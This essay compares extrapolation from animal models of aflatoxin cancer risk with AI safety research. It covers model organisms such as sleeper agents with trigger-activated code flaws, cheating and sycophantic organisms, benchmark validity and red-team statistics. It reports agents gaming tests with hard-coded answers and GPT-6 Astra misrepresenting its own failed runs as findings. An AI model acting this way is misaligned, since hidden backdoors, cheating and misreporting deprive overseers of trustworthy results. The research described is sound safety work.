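Aflatoxin does little harm until liver enzymes oxidise it to an unstable compound called an epoxide, which can bind to DNA and cause mutations. Other enzymes can detoxify the epoxide before it binds by attaching it to a small molecule called glutathione. A species might therefore be resistant because it makes little epoxide or because it removes the epoxide quickly. Eaton and colleagues give figures for both steps.

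| | Mouse | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of making the epoxide (human = 1) | about 5 | about 3 | 1 |
| Glutathione enzyme activity against the epoxide (rat = 1) | about 50 | 1 | little or none |
| Toxin bound to liver DNA after a dose (rat = 100) | 1.2 | 100 | no controlled dose |

Mice convert aflatoxin to its epoxide faster than rats do, so their resistance must come from disposing of the epoxide. When researchers depleted the glutathione in mice, binding to DNA rose thirtyfold. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation*, a review of cancer research, reports that mice lacking the gene for the main protective enzyme also become sensitive to liver damage from the toxin. Human livers have very little of this protection. Trott recounts that aflatoxin also caused the same kind of mutation in human cells in a dish as in living rats. Steel concludes that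 the rat is a better model for people than the mouse is.

Evidence from people supports this, though checking the animal results against human cases took decades. *Aflatoxins and Human Health* describes a Shanghai study that compared 50 people who developed liver cancer with 267 who did not. Those with traces of aflatoxin in their urine had five times the risk, after adjustment for hepatitis B and smoking. For those with both aflatoxin and hepatitis B, the relative risk was 59. *Fifty Years of Aflatoxin Research in Qidong, China* reports that maize from Qidong, a peninsula near the mouth of the Yangtze, caused cancer in ducks and rats. After economic reforms in the 1980s, people there switched from maize to rice. *65 Years on—Aflatoxin Biomarkers Blossoming* says the resulting fall in exposure probably contributed to a drop of nearly 70 per cent in liver cancer over 30 years, during which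 hepatitis B stayed as common among the patients.

### How far process tracing goes

The biology is more complicated than the table suggests. Gerdemann and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, treated liver cells from all three species and found that rat cells attached the epoxide to glutathione about as well as mouse cells did. They judged the overall patterns of breakdown products "hardly comparable". Yet the rat cells had much more toxin bound to their DNA and proteins than the mouse cells. This favours Steel's advice to compare a late stage, since the damage differed between the species even though the expected cause of that difference did not. It also suggests that biologists may be wrong about which earlier stages matter.

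Process tracing is even weaker for estimating amounts. It can support the claim that aflatoxin causes cancer in people, but not a claim about how many cases a given exposure will cause. Trott notes that Steel's evidence showed less DNA damage in rats than in human cells, which would make the rats' risk a lower bound for the human risk. But Trott adds that a sceptic would want to compare rat cells with human cells. Gerdemann's comparison of cells from three species found the most DNA damage in the rat cells, according to the review *Aflatoxin B1*, so it is doubtful that the rats' risk is a lower bound.

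Laboratories also use unrealistically high doses, because low doses produce too little to measure. Kamdem and colleagues tested human liver enzymes at 25 micromolar and above, and concluded that the enzyme CYP3A4 makes most of the epoxide. Gallagher and colleagues included much lower concentrations. They calculated that at 0.1 micromolar, which is closer to what a human liver encounters, a different enzyme, CYP1A2, makes over 95 per cent of the epoxide. Eaton and colleagues agree with Gallagher. If they are right, the high dose changed the mechanism as well as speeding it up, so simply scaling the result down would give the wrong answer. Testing low doses can take many animals, and researchers needed 40,000 trout to find the dose that gives tumours to one in a thousand.

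According to Khosrowi, Reiss raises a more basic doubt about whether the aflatoxin researchers escaped the circle at all, given how much they already knew about people. Khosrowi adds that their problem was easier than most. People had already eaten the toxin and developed cancer, and the question was whether one had caused the other. Khosrowi calls this *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, nobody has yet tried the intervention in the target. For example, bed nets reduce malaria if people hang them over their beds, but some people use them for fishing. In a region that has never had free nets, researchers cannot learn from past behaviour which use people would choose. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net. Safety tests on an AI system before its release also require predictive extrapolation.

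### AI models with a planted fault

AI safety researchers have borrowed the term *model organism* from biology for a language model they deliberately train to deceive, cheat or hide a goal. The closest biological counterpart is a strain of mice bred to get tumours. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one model organism that learns five ways to cheat, including hard-coding the answers to tests and picking lenient graders. Another trains only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. If this model also confirms wrong answers, it has become sycophantic.

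The best-known early model organisms are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, which showed that such training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment did not measure how often ordinary training produces one.

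Other planted behaviours are fragile. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a model that had learned a desirable outlook from answers written by another model. Further training on harmless, unrelated material could erase the outlook while leaving the model's general abilities intact. The outlook lasted better if the original training had included some of the model's own answers. So when a safety method removes a planted fault, researchers need to check whether other training would have removed it too.

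Ward (2026), in *Three types of model organism*, sorts organisms by their purpose, which also determines what kind of claim they can support.

*Worst-case* organisms are built to be as hard as possible for a safety method to handle. A password-locked model, for instance, hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If testers can bring out the ability without the password, they have some reason to think no ordinary model could hide it from them. This is the only one of Ward's types meant to support something like an absence claim, and the inference fails if the real case is harder than the organism. One commenter on Ward's post objected to resting security on the hope that the organism is harder. Ward replied that researchers need good reason to believe it is.

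*Natural* model organisms come from a small, plausible change to ordinary training. In emergent misalignment research, models trained on a narrow set of bad outputs, such as risky financial advice, began to misbehave on unrelated topics. Such results support existence claims about realistic training. If researchers also train a control model without the change, they can make comparative claims about the change's effect.

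Researchers train the trait directly into *constructed* organisms, by a route that no developer would use. Ward's example is a model that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained to scheme. The researchers want to learn how a scheming model would behave in general, so the findings have to carry over to a system that acquired the trait in some other way. Ward proposes building the organism by several independent methods, since a behaviour that appears in every version is more likely to appear in the real system.

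### One quirk, seven ways to train it

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in this way. It studied interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine the inside of a network for signs of what it has learned. Researchers often judge such a tool by whether it can find the trait planted in an organism, hoping that it will find natural faults too. The team trained 61 organisms from two small open models, each with one of three harmless quirks: treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters.

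The team planted each quirk in seven ways. Organisms learned it from sample conversations, from documents such as news articles that conveyed it indirectly, or from pairs of answers with one marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each of these three methods had a second version in which half the training data was unrelated material. The seventh method, the most realistic, repeated a stage of the original model's own training with the quirk worked into the data. Because a frequent quirk is easier to detect, the team adjusted the training until organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, nearly all within 6 percentage points of the one trained by the realistic method.

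The tools' success still varied widely. One tool, the activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent in the realistic versions. The team also trained 96 models to imitate either organisms or models that had been instructed to show the quirk. For imitators of trained organisms, the average success rate was 16.3 per cent, and 5.6 per cent when the original organism had learned by DPO.

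The experiments revealed no simple rule for predicting which organisms would be hard to read. In eight comparisons, adding unrelated data lowered the oracle's score twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Switching to the other base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the most readable organisms. Chance does not seem to explain the differences, at least for the cake quirk, because reshuffling the training data changed little.

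This is a problem for anyone who uses ordinary organisms as worst cases, because they may be among the easier cases. The experiment shows that the training recipe can matter this much even when the outward behaviour is nearly the same. But the quirks were harmless and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model with a dangerous trait is unknown.

### Testing an organism for realism

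Some of this variation may come from damage done in training. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, describe organisms that learned to decide whether to buy a car by answering only yes or no, and then gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. They propose that researchers check that the trait appears when its trigger is present and only then, and that the organism keeps its base model's knowledge and ability to chat.

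Their other tests measure naturalness. In one, researchers give a second language model reasoning from the organism and from its base model, and measure how often it identifies the source correctly. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. In another, researchers average the difference between the organism's activations and the base model's over 10,000 ordinary passages of web text, translate that difference into words, and count how many relate to the planted trait. In a realistic organism none should, because the passages are unrelated to the trait.

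Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published organisms by DPO. The originals had scored 85.7 per cent of the base model's level for chat quality and only 46.7 per cent for the naturalness of their reasoning, and retraining significantly improved both. They also built organisms with faults that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as a tendency to choose aggressive treatment for young patients or low doses for Asian ones. Mixing in ordinary chat data, which other researchers recommend for realism, made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms picked up the formatting and style of the chats. A better method was to average the trained organism's weights with those of its base model:

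W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_trained

Setting q to 1 gives the trained organism, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. In one organism with the age bias, lowering q to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak. As q fell, the organism's accuracy on general medical questions rose from 82 to 97 per cent of the base model's level.

An AI auditor then tried to discover the bias in 163 of the medical organisms. A tool that translates activations into words exposed more of the racial bias in organisms with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but less of the gender bias in those with better chat quality (−0.40). Damage to the organisms can therefore make a tool look better or worse depending on the trait, so no single correction would work for every trait. Wang and colleagues note that these are only correlations, and warn that researchers might train organisms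 to pass the tests without making them more realistic.

A deeper problem with the tests is that they compare an organism with its own base model. The target is a model that acquired its fault during ordinary training, and it may differ from its base model in ways the organism does not. To know whether the organism resembles the target, researchers would need such a model to study, which brings back the extrapolator's circle.

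### Studying failures that have not happened yet

Some alignment researchers expect work on model organisms to contribute almost nothing to the safety of advanced AI. They argue that the findings will not hold even for moderately stronger systems, and that the work concentrates on scheming, which is only one of the ways AI could cause a disaster. The usual reply is that the systems that will have these failures do not exist yet, so nobody can study the failures in them, and waiting for them may mean waiting too long. Biologists face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) quotes Hunter's paradox that researchers will be able to do without animals only once they understand the basic mechanisms of biology, and that gaining this understanding will take many more animal experiments.

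The reply is a good reason to do the research, but it does not justify any particular inference from the results. Mice would have been just as misleading about aflatoxin if there had been no rats. But the objection is too sweeping, because the sleeper agents did not have to resemble future systems closely to show that a model can keep a hidden behaviour through safety training.

Some of these failures have already appeared. Szablewski and colleagues point to ordinary models that have developed deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) without anyone intentionally training them to. For these faults, researchers can compare a model trained to misbehave with a naturally occurring case, which makes the problem closer to Khosrowi's attributive kind.

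### What process tracing would need in a neural network

According to Khosrowi, process tracing was possible for aflatoxin because biologists knew the mechanism in animals, how much the effect varied between species, and which differences in the mechanism caused the variation. For AI organisms, Szablewski and colleagues have begun to measure the variation between training methods, and Wang and colleagues have begun to look for its causes. Knowledge of the mechanism is mostly missing, since researchers only partly understand how neural networks produce their behaviour. The encyclopedia raises this as a problem for using networks as stand-ins for animals and people, with which networks also share no ancestry. An AI organism is closer to its target because both may come from the same base model. This gives some reason to expect them to share mechanisms, but a planted trait may still work differently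 from a natural one.

AI researchers have one advantage over toxicologists, which is that they can run experiments on a copy of the target that nobody could run on a person, and can record or alter any activation. But they have difficulty understanding what they record. The tools that Szablewski and colleagues tested generally worked best when they could compare an organism with the model it came from, and many deployed models have no obvious counterpart to compare them with. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but those may have the same fault if it arose early in training.

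Process tracing also needs a bottleneck, a stage through which every effect has to pass. Everything a language model writes passes through its final layer, but comparing models there is hardly different from comparing their behaviour. The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is a more informative candidate. Among the medical organisms, the more often a model's reasoning openly relied on the patient's race, gender or age, the better the auditor did at finding the bias without interpretability tools (a correlation of 0.79). But some organisms also chose the biased answer without mentioning the bias. Written reasoning is therefore not a true bottleneck, and a model whose reasoning looks clean may still have the fault.

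## Benchmark scores as evidence about professional work

A law firm that wants an AI system to do legal research will probably see a benchmark score before it sees any of the system's work. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. The firm wants to know whether memos written with the system's help will be correct. Concluding from the score that they will be takes several steps, and different people usually supply the evidence for each.

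*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses the example of an imaginary group of employment lawyers in Ontario. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a base model, the trained network on its own. A product built on that model searches a legal database and drafts a memo from the cases it finds. A lawyer checks the memo line by line, and the firm decides whether to adopt the product. The target system is this whole arrangement, including the lawyer, but the score describes only the base model answering set questions.

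### Validity as an argument

Some specialists in educational testing, including Michael Kane, tie validity to a particular use of a score. On this view, whoever proposes a use has to set out the inferences behind it and support each one. Suppose a university uses an algebra test to decide which students can skip a remedial course. Careful marking is evidence that the answers were scored correctly, but the university also has to support its assumptions that students who do well on these questions would do well on others like them, that algebra scores go with success in calculus, and that strong students are better off without the course.

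Reynolds accepts all this and adds that "warranted links don't automatically make a warranted chain". In symbols, with C₁ and C₂ as two inferences and C₂ ∘ C₁ as the first followed by the second:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Two sound, favourable results do not establish that a product writes reliable legal memos. Suppose one study shows that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and another shows that reviewing lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in a product's drafts. The product could still fail to find a controlling case, one that decides the legal point, on 20 per cent of requests. Nobody would notice, because the remaining citations are genuine and the lawyers' instructions do not require a fresh search. One memo in five would then have a serious defect.

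Reynolds largely concedes that this adds nothing to Kane, since a complete argument for using a score would already list the assumptions that connect its steps. The contribution is practical, because in AI the developer, the vendor and the customer each produce a piece of evidence, and often nobody writes out the complete argument.

### One score, several generalisations

The first step, inferring a capability from a score, is already uncertain, as Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds illustrates. Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems to support the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented a rival property, *grue*. An emerald is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but that generalisation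 predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

A high score on a legal benchmark fits several generalisations equally well. The model may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering legal questions when it has the relevant text in front of it, or at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. The difference shows only when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. To find out which generalisation is right, testers would have to change the condition they suspect matters, for instance by withholding the relevant text, because more questions written to the same templates would not distinguish between them.

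Goodman preferred properties that people have long used in successful predictions, such as "green". "Good at legal reasoning" has such a record for human lawyers, but much less of one for language models. Reynolds asks only that evaluators state which generalisation they are making, so that others can test it, and does not rely on Goodman's criterion.

Many benchmarks also have weak construct validity. Reynolds cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that documented this weakness across 445 language-model benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also grades benchmarks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had newly graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and that four others lacked enough published information for a verdict.

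In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of records of what AI agents did during tests and compared them with reports from safety organisations. Some scores were too high because agents had looked up the answers online or returned hard-coded solutions. Others were too low because a tool was missing or the marking was too strict. On one benchmark of airline customer service, faulty and ambiguous tasks meant that scores understated what leading agents could do reliably by nearly half. A score can also conceal harm, such as an agent refunding or charging a customer more than double the correct amount.

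### The audit, field by field

Reynolds proposes that evaluators describe each study in five fields and check whether the end of one step matches the start of the next. The descriptions below cover the two ends of the chain for the law firm.

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Firm's intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A named build of the base model | Model, database index, prompts, citation checker and lawyer's review |
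| Population | Further questions written to the same templates | Requests about termination clauses or reasonable notice in Ontario |
| Conditions | Relevant texts supplied with the question | Live search of the firm's licensed database |
| Outcome | Answer agrees with a reference answer | Serious defect left in the final memo |
| Period | Date of the test | The next six months |

The *object* changes most. Vendors of legal research tools once judged whole products by a single component, advertising them as free of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) because they drew on trusted legal databases. One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that the vendors offered no evidence for these claims. In their own preregistered evaluation, tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries,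 and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. These rates are a poor guide to the products on sale in late 2026, but they show how wrong it can be to infer good answers from a good database.

The *population* is the rule that determines which cases count. The benchmark's questions are short and self-contained, while the firm's requests come from client files and may involve conflicting authorities. Calling both "legal tasks" hides this difference.

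Test conditions can affect results even when the underlying model stays the same. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two benchmarks on bias and safety to GPT-5.3 Instant, both through ChatGPT's public website and through the programming interface that testers normally use. They asked each question three times by each route, with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses. Without search, the website's answers were less accurate on both benchmarks. Switching search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, and on one benchmark it made the website the more accurate route. A legal product that searches before it answers differs from its base model in a similar way, though this study doesn't show whether search would help or hurt its performance.

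The *outcome* also changes. A 10-point rise in benchmark accuracy is not the same as a 10-point fall in the share of defective memos, so someone has to measure how the two are related. The *period* matters too, because a vendor may replace the model or update the database while keeping the product's name, and the firm then has no evidence about the new version. Reynolds suggests testing on later files, and testing again whenever a component changes materially.

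The five fields are a checklist, with the same limitation as Weisberg's list of features for the Bay model. Someone who fills them in can see that two studies differ, but needs knowledge of law and of language models to judge which differences matter.

### When the studies match but the chain fails

A chain can fail even if all five fields match. Suppose two products each draft memos for the same 100 requests, and the same lawyers review every draft. The product with the higher benchmark score makes fewer mistakes, but most of them are missing cases, which are hard to spot. The other product's mistakes are mostly invented citations, which any reviewer can catch.

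| | Higher-scoring product | Lower-scoring product |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defects caught in review | 7 | 38 |
| Defective final memos | 3 | 2 |
| Forecast from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90 per cent, leaving three defective memos from the first product and two from the second. The product that looked better therefore has more defective memos after review. Applying the 90 per cent average to both products would wrongly forecast one from the first and four from the second.

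Reynolds states the general condition in terms of probability. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The first study gives P(D | B), the chance of a defective draft at a given score. The second gives P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over products. The formula needs P(Z | D, B), the chance that it survives in drafts from a product with that particular score. The average is a safe substitute only if the score provides no further information about the success of the review once the state of the draft is known. Reynolds gives a plausible reason why it might: better models may make more fluent errors, which reviewers are likelier to trust.

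### Testing the firm's own work

The firm can avoid much of this by measuring its own memos. In Reynolds's design, it freezes the product and takes 200 later client files for each of its two kinds of request. Before anyone sees the product's output, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. Scorers who do not know the source of a memo count its defects before and after the lawyer's review. The product also drafts each memo a second time with irrelevant but similar-looking cases near the top of its search results. This distortion tests whether it can tell relevant cases from irrelevant ones that rank highly.

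The firm decides in advance that it must be 95 per cent confident that the defect rate is below 3 per cent, and that no final memo may contain a citation that can't be traced to a source. Reynolds made up the results below to show how the method works.

| Request | Defective drafts (of 200) | Defective after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 | 1 | at most 2.35% | Supported |
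| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | at most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice | 52 | 18 | at least 5.90% | Defeated |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | at least 8.41% | Defeated |

One defect in 200 memos is a rate of 0.5 per cent, but a sample of 200 would still contain one defect or none about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 2.35 per cent. Like the 200 clean runs in the mock office, 200 memos without a bad citation are consistent with a true rate of about 1.5 per cent.

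A study like this supports a narrow claim about termination-clause memos without using the benchmark. Reynolds calls this *replacement*, as opposed to *composition*, where one study's result is used in the next. The local study also doesn't confirm that the benchmark predicts legal work. It involves only one product with one score, so the score cannot explain why some memos had defects and others did not. Testing whether the benchmark predicts legal work would require running several products with different scores on the same requests.

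Such a study is expensive, and Reynolds accepts lighter checks for narrower or less risky uses. A firm could also abuse the method by narrowing its claim after testing until the product passed. Declaring the claim in advance makes this harder but does not prevent it.

### How the format of a question changes a safety score

Safety benchmarks raise the same problem, because most popular ones use multiple-choice questions, while customers usually ask for free text. In one experiment of 4,400 evaluations, Gringras (2026, *Safety Under Scaffolding*) gave five models the same questions in both formats. Without the answer options, scores rose by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ, a test of social bias, and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge included for comparison, scores fell by 9.2 points.

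In Gringras's comparison, a program picked out the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while another language model judged the free-text answers. The gap between the two formats therefore reflects the whole procedure, including the marking, and Gringras does not conclude that models are safer when they write freely. The gap is still enough to undermine claims about how often a model behaves in a certain way. A developer who reports that a model is unbiased 90 per cent of the time has to say which format and marker produced that figure.

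The format can also change without the tester knowing. In the main study, six leading models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or inside one of three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than 2 points. The third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a task among several calls to the model and combines the results. When it split a multiple-choice question, it usually dropped the answer options, so the model answered what looked like an open-ended question.

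Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Reynolds reports data from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median change on individual questions was 6.8 percentage points, but gains on some questions offset losses on others, so the median net change in score was 0.7 points. A firm that depends on one kind of question could see a large change that doesn't show in the overall score.

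### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares a programming benchmark's automated marking with project maintainers' judgement of the same work. The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix, and a program marks it by running tests. In a real project, a maintainer reads the fix and decides whether to merge it into the main code. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, which account for 95 of the problems. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

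Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem.

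METR's comparison of benchmark scores with merge rates applies only to the conditions it studied, so it can't be used as a general way to convert one into the other. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a fix after reviewers comment, and METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The maintainers were also reviewing old issues without their usual automatic checks. METR found some evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. However, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the leading model at each date, so it is unclear from these data whether the gap is widening.

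The key also depends on the benchmark staying sound. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or solutions in training (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Contamination would raise the score without making maintainers any more likely to accept the code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests can also be too strict, because programmers write them to check one specific change and not every valid solution. That error seems to have been small in METR's sample, where maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of the 27 problems they checked.

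### The newest models on real work

On November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the index's top two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

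In an earlier round in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish, so 22 per cent of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

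These studies avoid several of the gaps in the legal chain, because Epoch judged real tasks by the standard it applies to its staff. But they cover a handful of tasks at one organisation, and the choice of tasks makes the models look worse. Epoch removed a chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks therefore cannot show what share of Epoch's work AI can do.

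The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects, which came from 358 freelancers and include architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, an older model than those Epoch tested in November. The best agent had managed 2.5 per cent when the index began eight months earlier. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which may account for some of the increase.

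### Ranking models by their scores

A benchmark score that doesn't predict a model's success rate may still show which of two models is better. METR accepts this use of benchmarks, and its data support it when the difference in scores is large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 problems and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, and maintainers also accepted a much larger share of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fixes. Smaller differences were less reliable. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but maintainers accepted hardly more of its fixes than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-5 passed on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR judged GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

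An overall ranking can also be wrong for a particular job. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

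Safety rankings seem even less stable. On the same sycophancy questions, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a comparison made without the scaffold could mislead a customer who uses it. Reynolds also cites Jung and colleagues (2026), who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people and then observed them in matching practical tasks. For sexism and racism, the models' order on the questionnaires was the opposite of their order in the tasks.

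A law firm can therefore use a large difference on a relevant benchmark to decide which products to try first. Reynolds also accepts this kind of screening. If the leading products score similarly, the firm will learn more by giving each one the same sample of the firm's own requests and comparing the memos after its lawyers have reviewed them.

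## What a red-team exercise shows when it finds nothing, and when it finds something

Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to make a system fail, whereas people who write benchmark questions usually want them to resemble the work the system will do. A red team that took over the mock office would write messages meant to get the system to open the salary file, rather than run 200 ordinary working days. If 30 of 100 messages worked, the company would have 30 failures to study after a few hours. Ordinary mail might not produce one in a year.

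This choice of inputs is a distortion. It makes rare failures visible, but the rate at which they occur in the test no longer shows how often they will occur in use. The 30 per cent applies to the red team's messages, and a real firm might receive a message like those every day or never.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy about 18 per cent of the time on prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models handled them badly. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056 per cent of the model's turns would be flagged for harassment, a rate some 300 times lower. OpenAI warns against reading the higher figure as typical. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that replayed conversations predicted real misbehaviour better than adversarially selected ones did.

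### What 300 clean trials rule out

Suppose the red team finds nothing. If the system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent. For 300 trials,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A system that failed more than 1 per cent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. The 1 per cent figure comes from dividing 3 by the number of trials, a shortcut called the "rule of three" that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical studies in 1983.

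At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but testers cannot establish that from 300 trials. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million uses, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

Even the 1 per cent bound applies to real use only if the testers sampled inputs as they occur in real use. Otherwise the real failure rate can be higher, even if the red team tried to write harder inputs than customers would send. Suppose the system opens the salary file whenever a message is in Portuguese, and the red team wrote all 300 messages in English. In a Lisbon office, the system would fail on nearly every message. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, without an assumption linking the test inputs to the deployment inputs,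 a clean test sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

### Kaur's three conditions

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and tries to calculate which claims they support. An inference from a test to deployment must meet three conditions. *Statistical sufficiency* means the test has enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. *Distributional validity* means the test inputs represent deployment inputs. *Structural generalisation* means good results extend beyond the test prompts, so that passing reflects a general property of the model and not just a learned response to familiar wording.

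For statistical sufficiency, Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p or that it is half of p. The clean result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 per cent, 520 clean trials multiply the odds by about 0.07, so someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a chance of about 7 per cent. If p is 0.1 per cent, the multiplier is 0.77 and the chance falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent. The rarer the harm, the less a clean result means, as the number of clean trials needed for each claim shows:

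| Claim | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

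How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay would need the amount of evidence in the bottom row. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, finding nothing cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

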